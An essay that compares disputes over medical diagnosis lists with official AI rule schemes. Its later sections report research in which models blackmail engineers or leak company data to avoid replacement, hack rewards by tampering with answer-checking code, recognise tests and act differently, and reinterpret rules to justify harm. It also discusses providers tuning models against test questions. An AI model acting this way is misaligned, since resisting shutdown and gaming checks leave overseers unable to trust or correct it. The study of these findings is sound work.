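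The pattern across panels is weaker evidence than it looks. A leading expert on psychosis has probably run drug trials, so a panel on psychosis would have many industry ties even if companies took no interest in the DSM. The outcomes were also mixed. The mood disorders panel dropped the bereavement exclusion, which made more people eligible for antidepressants. But attenuated psychosis syndrome, which could have opened a large market for antipsychotic drugs, did not become an official diagnosis, although ten of the 12 members of the psychosis panel had industry ties. A better test would be whether panels with more ties widened their criteria more. The data exist, but with only 13 panels the test would detect only a strong link.

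Disclosure may not help much. The editors of PLoS Medicine, which published Cosgrove and Krimsky's study, suggested in *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012) that declaring an interest might make bias worse.

Allen Frances thinks money is a smaller problem than specialists' attachment to their own diagnoses. He says people who have spent their careers on a diagnosis will always want to expand it, whoever pays them. "Always" is too strong, since by some measures the DSM-5 panel made autism harder to qualify for. Frances wants a neutral board to have the final say, with specialists only advising it. The board would include many family doctors, because they write 80% of American prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. Cosgrove and Krimsky proposed nearly the same rule for experts with industry ties, whom the APA could consult when it found nobody independent.

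### The vote on homosexuality

DSM-I classified homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance" and DSM-II as a sexual deviation. *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) explains that psychiatrists had based their theories largely on patients who sought treatment, and sometimes on prisoners. Researchers who studied other people reached different conclusions. Alfred Kinsey's surveys found homosexuality to be far more common than psychiatrists believed. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the test results of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them patients, and found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men. American psychiatrists mostly ignored this work.

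Gay activists disrupted the APA's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. The APA then gave them places on its programme, and in 1972 a gay psychiatrist, John Fryer, spoke in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous" about discrimination within the profession. Meanwhile, Robert Spitzer looked for what the recognised disorders had in common. He concluded that nearly all regularly caused distress or general impairment in social functioning, and that homosexuality did not. Several APA committees agreed, and in December 1973 the trustees removed the diagnosis.

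Psychoanalysts who objected to the trustees' decision petitioned for a referendum. In 1974, 58% of the roughly 10,000 members who voted upheld the decision. Opponents have complained ever since that a vote can't settle a scientific question.

Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of Pluto from the class of planets*, point out that no single discovery led psychiatrists to stop classifying homosexuality as a disorder, and that activists' protests started the debate. The activists made psychiatrists look at evidence that had mostly come from others, including Hooker's study, which was by then more than a decade old.

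As a political compromise, the APA also added a diagnosis for people distressed by their same-sex attraction, and it kept a version of this diagnosis in DSM-III. Critics asked whether people unhappy about being short were mentally ill too. The diagnosis didn't meet the general definition of a disorder that Spitzer's work had produced, and the APA dropped it in 1987.

Advocates have also added categories. In the 1970s, Vietnam veterans and psychiatrists who worked with them campaigned for a diagnosis that covered the lasting effects of combat, and DSM-III included post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in 1980. Veterans had a financial interest, since a recognised diagnosis supports a claim for disability pay. PTSD was later one of the most reliable diagnoses in the DSM-5 field trials.

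### Soviet psychiatry

The Soviet state used psychiatric diagnoses to lock up its critics. Andrei Snezhnevsky, the country's most powerful psychiatrist, taught that schizophrenia could develop so slowly that a patient might seem almost normal for years. Doctors who diagnosed this "sluggish schizophrenia" could cite signs such as stubbornness or a preoccupation with reforming society.

Other labels served the same purpose. Pyotr Grigorenko, an army general, campaigned for the Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin had deported. In 1969 a panel of psychiatrists in Tashkent found him sane. The authorities then sent him to the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, where a second panel diagnosed a paranoid disorder with reformist ideas, and the authorities kept him confined until 1974. American psychiatrists who examined him a few years later found no mental illness. Semyon Gluzman, a young psychiatrist in Kyiv who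 had written a report defending Grigorenko's sanity, got seven years in a labour camp and three in exile.

Many of the doctors may have been sincere. Walter Reich, an American psychiatrist who studied the Soviet system, argued that some had learned such a broad idea of schizophrenia that a person who risked prison for a principle really did look ill to them. But a broad category wasn't enough by itself. In the early 1970s, a WHO study of nine countries found that psychiatrists in Washington, like those in Moscow, diagnosed schizophrenia more freely than those elsewhere, but the Soviet authorities could also choose the panel, replace it if they disliked its finding, and imprison a doctor who disagreed.

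The correction came mainly from abroad. The World Psychiatric Association condemned the abuse in 1977. The Soviet society resigned in 1983 when it faced expulsion, and admitted the abuse in 1989 in order to rejoin.

### Gaming, old age and stroke

Three disputes over the ICD-11 had much lower stakes, but they show how differently pressure can work on the same list.

WHO defines gaming disorder as losing control over gaming, putting it before other activities and continuing despite harm, normally for at least a year. Trade associations for the games industry in several countries asked WHO to drop the diagnosis. They had an obvious commercial interest, but some independent researchers agreed that the evidence was weak and that parents and doctors would mistake enthusiasm for illness. The APA had also been cautious, and in 2013 it put a similar diagnosis in Section III of DSM-5, outside the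 main text. Clinicians who supported WHO replied that patients were already asking for treatment, and that a code would make treatment easier to fund and study. Some critics also suspected that Asian governments had pressed WHO to include the diagnosis. WHO said it had relied on evidence and expert consensus, and its member states approved the ICD-11 with gaming disorder in 2019.

South Korea's health ministry wanted to adopt the diagnosis of gaming disorder, but the culture ministry, which promotes the country's large games industry, opposed it. The government set up a joint body in 2019 to settle the dispute, and years later it still had not reached a decision.

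WHO gave way in the dispute over how to classify old age. The ICD-10 had a code for "senility", which doctors used when they could find no more specific cause for an old person's decline or death, and WHO planned to call it "old age" in the ICD-11. In 2021 campaigners for older people, especially in Latin America, objected that doctors might write down a patient's age instead of looking for a treatable illness. Some researchers, by contrast, wanted ageing to be officially recognised as a condition, because this could help drugs against ageing win approval. Shortly before the ICD-11 took effect, WHO changed the title to "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity", which is clumsy but does describe a loss of function.

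Everyone in the stroke dispute agreed on what a stroke is but not on where to classify it. A blocked or burst blood vessel damages the brain, so stroke could reasonably go under either the circulatory or the nervous system. The ICD-10 listed it under the circulatory system. WHO moved it to the nervous system in an early draft of the ICD-11, then moved it back, which would have kept death statistics comparable with older ones. Neurologists protested in The Lancet that stroke was a brain disease and that the old heading hid the true burden of such diseases from the people who fund care. In 2017 WHO returned stroke to the nervous system chapter, where millions of deaths a year would now be counted.

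### Telling a correction from capture

It is more useful to ask whether people with no stake in a change can check the reasons for it, and whether those who disagree can safely say so, than to ask what motivated it. Motives don't separate the good changes from the bad ones. Gay activists, veterans and neurologists all had something to gain, and some Soviet psychiatrists may have believed what they wrote.

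The 1973 decision meets this standard well. Both sides argued in journals and at meetings, and the definition that justified the change later undermined the APA's compromise. The Soviet diagnoses fail the standard completely. DSM-5-TR falls in between because critics could speak freely but could not see the disclosures or the panels' reasons.

An open process makes it possible to correct a mistake, but the mistake can still last a long time unless someone presses for the correction. Psychoanalysts published their case against homosexuality in respectable journals for decades. Hooker's result took 16 years to affect the classification, and did so only after protesters disrupted a conference.

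### Who wrote China's 31 risks

The preface to China's standard for generative AI, published by the State Administration for Market Regulation, names 41 drafting organisations. Twenty-three are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Eight are universities. The other ten are state bodies and research institutes, including one institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The list includes no foreign AI developer, consumer group or user organisation.

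Companies therefore make up most of the bodies that wrote the test their own products have to pass. The most political part of the test came from the government's 2023 rules, not from the companies. They had more room to influence how to test for violations, and some of the choices suit them, such as a fairly lenient pass mark of 90% and letting providers write their own test questions. But the officials and academics may have wanted these choices too, since a test that no model could pass would have been useless for filing. The preface doesn't record who proposed what.

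The Chinese drafters were more open than the APA in one respect, because their preface names the companies that took part. However, while a Chinese company can argue that the 90% figure is too high, it can hardly argue that the ban on harming the national image is too broad.

A category becomes dangerous when disagreement with the authorities counts as a sign of it, as it did in Soviet psychiatry. Several of China's first eight risks come close to this. The consequences are very different, though. Soviet dissidents were confined, whereas chatbot users who ask about a forbidden subject get no answer.

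The American phrase "unsolicited ideological content" poses a milder form of the same risk. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that it could be code for deciding that certain content is ideological and its supplier is unwelcome. Unlike Grigorenko's doctors, McSherry can say so in public, and a supplier can go to court.

### What contractors won from GSA

The GSA clause has the best public record of how outsiders changed an official AI scheme, because GSA published its drafts and the comments on them. The March draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles of truthfulness and neutrality. After strong objections from industry, GSA issued a revised draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions in it, including protection for trade secrets and a chance to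 fix a problem before GSA terminates the contract. But the new draft was stricter about the principles, requiring contractors to "ensure" that their models followed them.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) answered that draft point by point. The coalition represents companies that sell to the government. The final clause met many of its requests:

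| What the coalition asked for | What the final clause does |
|---|---|
| Reasonable efforts in place of "must be truthful" | Requires "reasonable efforts" |
| Testable criteria in place of "neutral, nonpartisan" | Drops the neutrality duty and adds no criteria |
| A standard cap on decommissioning costs | Caps them at 25% of the order |
| No duty to report trivial breaches | Requires notice only of material violations |
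| Ownership of material that a contractor develops independently during the contract | Grants it |
| An exemption for AI features in commercial software | Covers document and productivity tools if AI is a material feature |

Some of the coalition's arguments were correct regardless of who made them. No language model can guarantee the truth, and a company that builds a service on somebody else's model can't control how neutral that model is. Other objections mostly shifted responsibility to someone else. Palantir called it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia, which publishes open models, complained that the draft put duties on publishers who never see government data. Both companies had a point, but if GSA had fully accepted both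 objections, nobody would have been responsible for the model. The final clause leaves the main contractor responsible.

Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, notes that the final text includes changes some industry groups requested, but this doesn't prove that industry caused them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other advocacy groups, which sell nothing to the government, had also objected to the "unbiased AI principles". GSA also added a definition of sensitive usage data that closely resembles a proposal by Jessica Tillipman, a law professor.

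This was mostly a correction by the standard that fits the medical cases, because anyone can read the arguments and people with opposite interests agreed on the main one. The coalition had also asked for an objective definition of neutrality and did not get one, so the correction was incomplete.

### Company seats in Europe

One way companies can influence the European rules is through the committee that writes formal standards for the AI Act, whose members come from national standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, found in early 2025 that more than half of the members worked for companies or consultancies and about 9% represented civil society. Taking part means paying for staff time and travel over several years, which Microsoft can afford more easily than a charity for disabled people can. These standards mainly concern high-risk uses such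 as hiring, so they don't decide the ten propensities in the code of practice.

Independent experts chaired the groups that wrote the code, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, and civil society groups complained that they did not have equal access. The drafters removed large-scale discrimination from the compulsory risks although some groups had campaigned to keep it, but this doesn't prove that the developers captured the process. The drafters may have been persuaded that discrimination fits poorly in a chapter about catastrophes, and nobody has published a record that would settle the question.

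### The case for letting companies in

Psychiatrists with industry ties argue that the panels need their expertise. Alan Schatzberg, who edited the chapter on movement disorders in DSM-5-TR, told The Transmitter that without people who have such ties it would be "hard, if not impossible" to find the necessary experts. Cosgrove calls this argument spurious and says that every medical discipline has hundreds of experts with no industry ties.

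The defence is stronger for AI than for psychiatry. Psychiatrists can study depressed patients without any company's permission. But only Anthropic could have drawn its sample of real conversations with Claude, and only a model's developer knows in detail what it trained the model on. A committee without company engineers could easily write a requirement that no supplier can meet, as GSA did when it demanded truthfulness without qualification.

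Frances's division of labour, in which specialists advise and others decide, would suit AI schemes well. Companies would advise on what is possible, and others would set the pass mark. GSA and the European code roughly follow this division, while the Chinese standard has companies among its drafters. The division works only if the people who decide know enough to tell what is technically impossible for companies from what is merely inconvenient. They will often need independent researchers with access to the same data as the companies.

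### Whether costs will drive the disputes

The medical cases suggest that the fiercest disputes over official AI schemes will be about the categories where someone has the most to lose, however strong or weak the science behind them is. Neurologists fought hard over stroke, even though there was no scientific disagreement about it. Hardly anyone outside psychiatry campaigns about dysthymic disorder, although it had the lowest reliability in WHO's main field study. This inference rests on a few famous disputes, and disputes are more likely to become famous when the stakes are high.

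The early evidence from AI mostly fits this pattern. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the European code in 2025, it accepted only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter contains the ten propensities, several of which nobody can yet measure well. xAI refused the other two chapters and complained in particular about copyright, where the cost of compliance is much clearer. When GSA asked about data rights and accountability, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement made nine comments on who owns and handles data and three on truthfulness, neutrality and related liability, though the draft also contained far more text about data.

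The four advocacy groups are evidence on the other side, because they had no contracts to lose and still made the neutrality principles one of their main concerns.

GSA's formal rulemaking will include another round of public comment, which can test this prediction. Before comments open, two people working separately could rank the provisions by cost to suppliers and by how vaguely GSA defines them. Once the comments are in, they could count the objections to each provision. They should count objections from commenters who sell nothing to the government separately, because contractors write most of the comments on purchasing rules and will complain about costs. The prediction is wrong if, in both groups, vague but cheap provisions draw as many objections as clear but expensive ones.

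## How developers and models respond to being classified

A supplier that fails to change a draft rule can still change its score under the final one. American hospitals and insurers have done this with diagnosis codes for decades, often without breaking the law. A label can also change people who have nothing to gain from it. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this the looping effect, and researchers have begun to test whether something similar happens to AI models, which learn partly from text about AI.

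### Pneumonia at two prices

Medicare pays hospitals a fixed price for each stay, based on the diagnosis-related group that the stay's ICD codes put it in. Each group has a weight, and the hospital gets roughly a base rate multiplied by that weight. With a base rate of $5,000, the hospital gets $5,000 for a stay with a weight of 1.0 and $8,000 for one with a weight of 1.6, whatever the treatment cost. This gives hospitals a reason to avoid waste, as intended, but also a reason to upcode, which means choosing the best-paying label that could apply to a case.

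A hospital can double its payment for a patient with simple pneumonia by classifying the illness as a complicated respiratory infection, according to The Incidental Economist's *Creeping Fraud*. Silverman and Skinner, in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, measured how often hospitals put patients with pneumonia or respiratory infections in the most expensive payment group, which paid about $2,000 more. Between 1989 and 1996, that group's share of these cases rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed non-profit, 23 at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 at those that had converted to for-profit.

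Sicker patients could explain some of this, but probably not why the rise was so much steeper at hospitals that had converted. The share also dropped after 1996, when hospitals faced lawsuits and bad publicity. This fits Silverman and Skinner's view that hospitals weigh the extra income from upcoding against the risk of penalties or a damaged reputation. Ownership was not the only factor, since non-profit hospitals in areas with many for-profit competitors upcoded almost as much as those competitors did.

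Some of the rise came from more accurate records, since a hospital gets paid more when it starts to record a complication it used to leave out. The Fiscal Times' *Incentives Spike Fee-for-Service Health Costs* (2012) notes that Medicare expected some upcoding when it introduced the groups, because hospitals had kept such poor records.

### Extra diagnoses in Medicare Advantage

The same incentive now operates on a larger scale in Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare in which private insurers cover 55% of eligible people. The government pays the insurer a yearly amount for each member, adjusted by a risk score that rises with the member's recorded diagnoses. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors by procedure, so they have little reason to record every condition.

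KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) gives the example of Mr Smith, a 73-year-old with diabetes and heart failure, whose insurer gets $12,000 a year for an average member. The payment for him is:

payment = $12,000 × (risk score / 1.067) × 0.941

Dividing by 1.067 keeps the average score near 1. Multiplying by 0.941 cuts the score by 5.9%, the minimum the law requires because insurers record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does. Mr Smith's score is 1.034, which brings the insurer $10,943. If the insurer searches his medical records and correctly finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, his score rises to 1.220 and the payment to $12,911, though he is no sicker than before.

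MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projects that members' risk scores in 2026 will be about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. The legal cut removes more than half of the excess. The remaining 4% costs the government $22 billion. (KFF gives $28 billion, which matches MedPAC's projection for 2025.)

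In its estimate, MedPAC assumes that people of the same age, sex, living situation and eligibility for other benefits are equally ill on average, whichever kind of Medicare they choose. If Medicare Advantage members were sicker, the estimate would be too high. MedPAC cites a study that checked this with laboratory data. It found that obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were no more common among Medicare Advantage members, although diabetes was.

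Insurers find many of the extra diagnoses by going back through medical records or giving members health assessments. In 2023, diagnoses that came only from these two sources were worth about $34 billion and accounted for about half of the excess.

### Why audits miss most of it

Medicare's auditors check whether a member's medical record supports each diagnosis the insurer submitted. Mr Smith meets the definition of obesity, so an auditor would approve that diagnosis. If the insurer had invented it, the auditor could discover this and make the insurer repay the money. To object to a diagnosis that meets the definition, the auditor would have to show that a doctor with no money at stake wouldn't have recorded it, and the auditor couldn't show that from Mr Smith's file. The pattern appears only when someone compares whole populations, as MedPAC does.

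False codes and excess coding are different problems that partly overlap. MedPAC points out that a fully documented diagnosis can add to the excess, and that an unsupported diagnosis adds nothing to it if it is just as common in traditional Medicare.

The audits have also been small. The audits of 2007 payments covered 201 members in each of 37 contracts and recovered $13.7 million. In September 2025 a federal court struck down a rule that would have let the government apply the error rate in a sample to many more members of the same contract. Larger audits would recover more of the money paid for false codes, but Mr Smith's code would still pass.

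Changing which labels affect payment has worked better. Between 2024 and 2026 the government phased in a new formula that removed or limited the diagnoses insurers recorded most aggressively. MedPAC estimates that this cut the excess by 2.9 percentage points a year, or 8.7 points in all. But the excess is projected to fall only about 7 points, from 17% in 2023 to 10% in 2026, which suggests that insurers kept finding more of the diagnoses that still raised payments.

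The 5.9% cut is cruder because it applies to every insurer. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans that coded so modestly that the cut lost them money, while eight organisations coded more than 20% above traditional Medicare's level and kept most of the gain. An AI authority that raised its pass mark to allow for test preparation would likewise penalise suppliers that hadn't prepared.

### Practising on the test questions

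Providers can do something close to upcoding on China's test of model outputs, which has a 90% pass mark, by choosing a mix of questions that raises a model's score. An auditor who read every question and checked every grade would find nothing false, as with Mr Smith's obesity.

Providers can also train their models for the test. The State Administration for Market Regulation suggests in its standard, as an example of a suitable safety measure, building a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, using it to optimise the model, and then testing the model again. Assessors look for such measures in the training records, so providers get credit for them.

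It is also sensible engineering, because a developer who finds a dangerous answer should fix it. It becomes a problem if the same questions then decide whether the model passes. The standard uses a different name for the question bank used in the 90% test and instructs providers to update it at least monthly. But neither the clause on training nor the instructions for building the bank require providers to keep the two sets of questions separate.

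Suppose a model gives unacceptable answers to 15% of all the questions a tester might ask, and so fails 300 questions in a bank of 2,000. The developer trains it on good answers to those 300, after which it fails only 20, and its score rises from 85% to 99%. If the model has learned only those answers, it will still fail 15% of new questions. If it has learned what was wrong with its old answers, it may do nearly as well on new questions as on the bank. The score is 99% in both cases, so a tester can tell them apart only by asking questions the developer hasn't used.

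A model can pass through repeated testing even if the developer improves nothing. A model with 89% acceptable answers has a 17% chance of passing one check by luck. If the developer makes ten changes that have no effect and retests the model on new questions after each, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. An authority that sees only the final result can't tell a lucky pass from a real improvement unless it asks how many attempts the developer made.

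### How well training carries over

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how well models follow rules that their final training did not demonstrate. In their invented world, a model picks one of five trading ships for each voyage, and a charter with seven rules determines the correct choice. The final training included examples of five of the rules, and the models learned to follow those almost perfectly.

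They did much worse on the other two rules. GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model with over 100 billion parameters, followed them 19% of the time, about the rate expected from choosing randomly among five ships. A second version, first trained on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about the charter, including both of these rules, followed them 53% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, the figures were 26% and 37%. So a model that scores close to 100% on the rules in its training examples may follow another rule in the same document only about half the time, even after extensive training on documents about it.

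Anthropic had a similar problem with a commercial model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from across the industry took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenarios like these, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations unlike the training scenarios.

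Models also sometimes recognise tests, and may then behave differently from how they would with a real user.

Medicare's experience suggests that providers will raise their official scores faster than they improve their models' behaviour, mostly by methods that an audit would allow. This is an inference, though Stray and colleagues report that American AI companies already tune their models against neutrality tests. The Chinese authorities could check the prediction by writing 1,000 new questions to the standard's specification, putting them to ten approved services, and comparing the results with the scores the providers reported. They should also run the old and new questions on a model that nobody has tuned for the test, in case the new ones are harder. The prediction is wrong if, after allowing for difficulty, the services score on average less than one point lower on the new questions.

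Keeping its benchmarks secret, as GSA proposes, would make them harder to practise for, which is the best argument for the proposal. But a supplier that failed would then find it hard to show that a question was unfair.

### Hacking's looping effect

Hospitals upcode because they know how much each diagnosis pays, but the looping effect doesn't require anyone to calculate a benefit. In Hacking's account, people who receive a label learn what others expect of someone who has it, and some come to feel or behave differently as a result. Doctors then revise the description to fit the changed patients, and the new description affects the next patients. Hacking therefore called the people that such labels describe "moving targets", unlike quarks, which don't change when they are classified. Labels also affect people through clinics, schools and support groups, so they can change people who have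 never read the definition.

Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality, in which a patient seems to have two or more separate selves. Psychiatrists considered it a rare curiosity until the 1970s. In 1973 the bestselling book *Sybil* described a woman with 16 personalities, and in 1980 DSM-III made the condition an official diagnosis. By 1986 an estimated 6,000 patients had received it. The first patients of this period had two or three personalities, but within a decade, according to Hacking, the average was 17. Some therapists encouraged patients to look for more. Doctors came to expect many personalities, and later patients tended to have them.

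The main criticism is that a rise in diagnoses doesn't prove that patients changed. Psychiatrists who treat the condition argue that their predecessors missed it or mistook it for schizophrenia. Earlier misdiagnosis explains the growing number of personalities per patient less well, though a therapist who expects to find more may also count more. Doctors' expectations, patients' behaviour and the written criteria all changed at about the same time, and nobody can test what would have happened without *Sybil*.

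Other critics, including the philosopher Rachel Cooper, deny that looping makes human categories fundamentally different from natural ones. Bacteria, for instance, become resistant to the drugs doctors use against them. Hacking replied that bacteria change without knowing how doctors classify them. AI models are hard to place in this distinction. Whether or not they are aware of anything, they learn from text, and much of that text describes how AI behaves.

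### Stories about good and bad AI

Researchers can train copies of one AI model on different descriptions of AI, an experiment that psychiatrists couldn't run on patients. Hu, Wright and colleagues reported an early attempt at Anthropic in January 2025, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the task's purpose, such as tampering with the code that checks the answers. One set of invented documents described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and another described it as never doing it. Neither set contained examples of the behavior.

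In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first set, which said that Claude cheats, and fell to 3.5% after the second, which said that it doesn't. However, one model got no worse after the first set, and another got no better after the second. Realistic post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, then removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour, though some small effects on milder behaviour remained.

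Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened earlier in training. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on about 550 billion tokens each, and varied only the text about AI. In two versions, about 1% of the training text consisted of invented articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice, behaving badly in one version and well in the other. The team tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with one good and one bad option. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the team used the rest to test whether the effects would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

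| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect that carried over fully to the held-back questions. The evidence that documents about badly behaved AI do harm is weaker. They raised the rate of bad choices from 45% to 51%, but random guessing would give 50%, so the rise may partly reflect confusion, and it did not carry over to the held-back questions. After post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text, which is the opposite of what a simple looping effect would produce. Tice and colleagues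 suggest that it may be easier to train a model out of a behaviour that its earlier training data described.

They also acknowledge that two-option questions are a simple test and that they could not afford to repeat each training run. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a harder test from March 2026 that used some of the same documents. OpenAI started with three copies of a model similar to its o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI and another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and gave the third neither set. It then trained all three to reason through math and coding problems, without any safety training.

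On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. In ordinary chat, the two models trained on extra documents did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models worked as agents, OpenAI found no significant difference on average. One possible explanation is that training on stories about AI misconduct makes the issue more prominent to a model, whichever way the stories end. If so, the topic of the text matters more than how it portrays AI. This would differ from the effect on Hacking's patients, who became more like the description of them.

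### Reading the rulebook

A government's list of faults and the commentary on it would resemble a rulebook more than a collection of stories. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested text of this kind in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents about different specifications. One specification attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same chats, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The documents influenced what the copies learned from these chats. The first came to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

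The method also worked on a more serious problem. Li and colleagues wrote a specification for how a model should respond to the threat of replacement, then tested two Qwen models as company email agents that discover they may be replaced. With both the documents and training examples, harmful actions such as leaking company data fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither the documents nor the examples alone reduced harmful actions nearly as much.

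The wording of the rules mattered too. Some models trained on bare rules reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. One Qwen model did this in 20% of cases. Adding detailed sub-rules reduced the rate to 12%, and explaining the reasons for the rules reduced it to 2%. Official lists of AI faults mostly contain bare rules.

Baines and colleagues found that such effects can be fragile. In their shipping world, they gave GLM-4.5-Air 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then 8,192 training examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

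### Whether official labels will loop

None of these experiments used an official list of AI faults or text written in response to one. They also used far more text than such a list is likely to prompt people to write. Tice and colleagues' main experiment added about 5.5 billion tokens of documents. If the Chinese standard is roughly 20,000 tokens long in translation, matching that would take about 275,000 documents of the same length. Matching the smallest amount they tested, 500 million tokens added late in training, would take 25,000.

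The experiments also test only the part of the loop in which text affects behaviour. In a complete loop, officials would revise their list to fit the changed models, and text about the new version would then change the next models. There is no evidence yet that this has happened with an official AI scheme. A developer can also interrupt the loop at any point by filtering the training text or adding examples. In the shipping experiment, 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens, so it seems likely that a developer's final training will usually matter more than anything a model has read about official labels.

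If labels do affect models, they may first change how the models describe themselves. A model trained on thousands of articles about politically neutral AI might call itself neutral and still help one side more than the other, much as the shipping model endorsed the charter while pursuing profit. An authority that relied on questionnaires would then record an improvement even though the model's behavior toward users had not improved.

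This is an inference from invented documents, and a researcher could test it with real ones. The researcher would train one copy of an openly available model on web text that includes what people have published about the American neutrality rules, in its natural proportion, and a second copy on the same text with that material removed. After identical post-training, the researcher would ask both copies whether they are neutral and give both the same set of new political requests. The inference is wrong if the copies differ as much in how they handle the requests as in how they describe themselves.

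## Revision, delay and national versions

A test can be revised when suppliers learn to pass it without improving their models, but medicine's experience suggests that revision gets harder as more people rely on a list, even if nearly everyone agrees that the new version is better. WHO's member states adopted the ICD-11 in 2019, but American hospitals still bill with a version of the ICD-10.

### What a revision breaks

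In 1999 the United States switched from the ICD-9 to the ICD-10 for coding deaths. The change alone cut the recorded number of deaths from influenza and pneumonia by about 30% and raised the number from Alzheimer's disease by about 55%. The ICD-10 had new rules for choosing between pneumonia and an underlying illness as the cause of death, and it put more kinds of dementia under Alzheimer's.

Government statisticians knew how much of the change was artificial because they had coded the same 1996 death certificates under both revisions. Without this double coding, the 1999 figures would have looked like a surge in Alzheimer's disease. Fabiano and Haslam relied on the same approach to compare editions of the DSM.

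Billing is harder to convert because so much else depends on the codes. The *ICD-11 Phase I Findings Report* (2023) from NCVHS, the committee that advises the US health secretary on health data, notes that only 24.3% of the old American billing codes had an exact match in the ICD-10 version. Insurers had to rewrite their payment rules, and hospitals had to replace software and retrain staff. The government set the switch for October 2013, then postponed it by a year. Congress postponed it again, and hospitals changed over in October 2015, 25 years after WHO's members had adopted the ICD-10.

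### The end of Asperger's disorder

A revision can also take away a label that people depend on. In 1994 DSM-IV introduced Asperger's disorder for people who had the social difficulties and narrow interests of autism but had learned to talk at the usual age. Clinicians could not consistently distinguish it from other forms of autism. Catherine Lord and colleagues studied 2,102 young people at 12 university clinics and found that the label a child got depended heavily on the clinic, although test scores were similar across the clinics. In 2013 DSM-5 merged Asperger's and several related diagnoses into autism spectrum disorder.

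Many people with Asperger's valued the name, and parents feared that their children would lose therapy or help at school. In 2012, James McPartland and colleagues found that only 25% of people with Asperger's would meet the draft criteria. The same year, Marisela Huerta and colleagues tested the criteria on 4,453 children with any of the old autism-related diagnoses and found that 91% would still qualify. McPartland's team used records that clinicians had collected in the early 1990s to test different criteria, so their figure was probably too low.

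The APA dealt with the fear by adding a note to the manual that anyone with a well-established DSM-IV diagnosis of Asperger's or a related disorder should receive the new diagnosis, so nobody had to qualify again. This was humane and probably made the merger possible. But it meant that two people with identical difficulties could get different diagnoses if one saw a doctor in 2012 and the other in 2014.

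The note also made the new criteria look less disruptive than they might have been. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) applied the old and new definitions to the same children's records from 2014, the two estimates of autism prevalence differed by only about 4%. But the new definition counted children who already had a diagnosis, so the estimates were bound to be fairly close. The American billing list, which follows the ICD-10, kept a separate code for Asperger's, so doctors could still bill for a disorder that the DSM no longer contained.

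American AI policy similarly protects existing arrangements. Vought requires neutrality and truth-seeking terms in every new order for a language model. Agencies should, where practicable, add these terms to existing contracts before they use an option to extend. Two agencies could therefore use the same model at the same time under different rules.

### Waiting for the ICD-11

The ICD-11 came into effect on 1 January 2022. According to WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation*, WHO stopped maintaining the ICD-10 in 2018, but countries may keep using it as long as they need to, without penalty.

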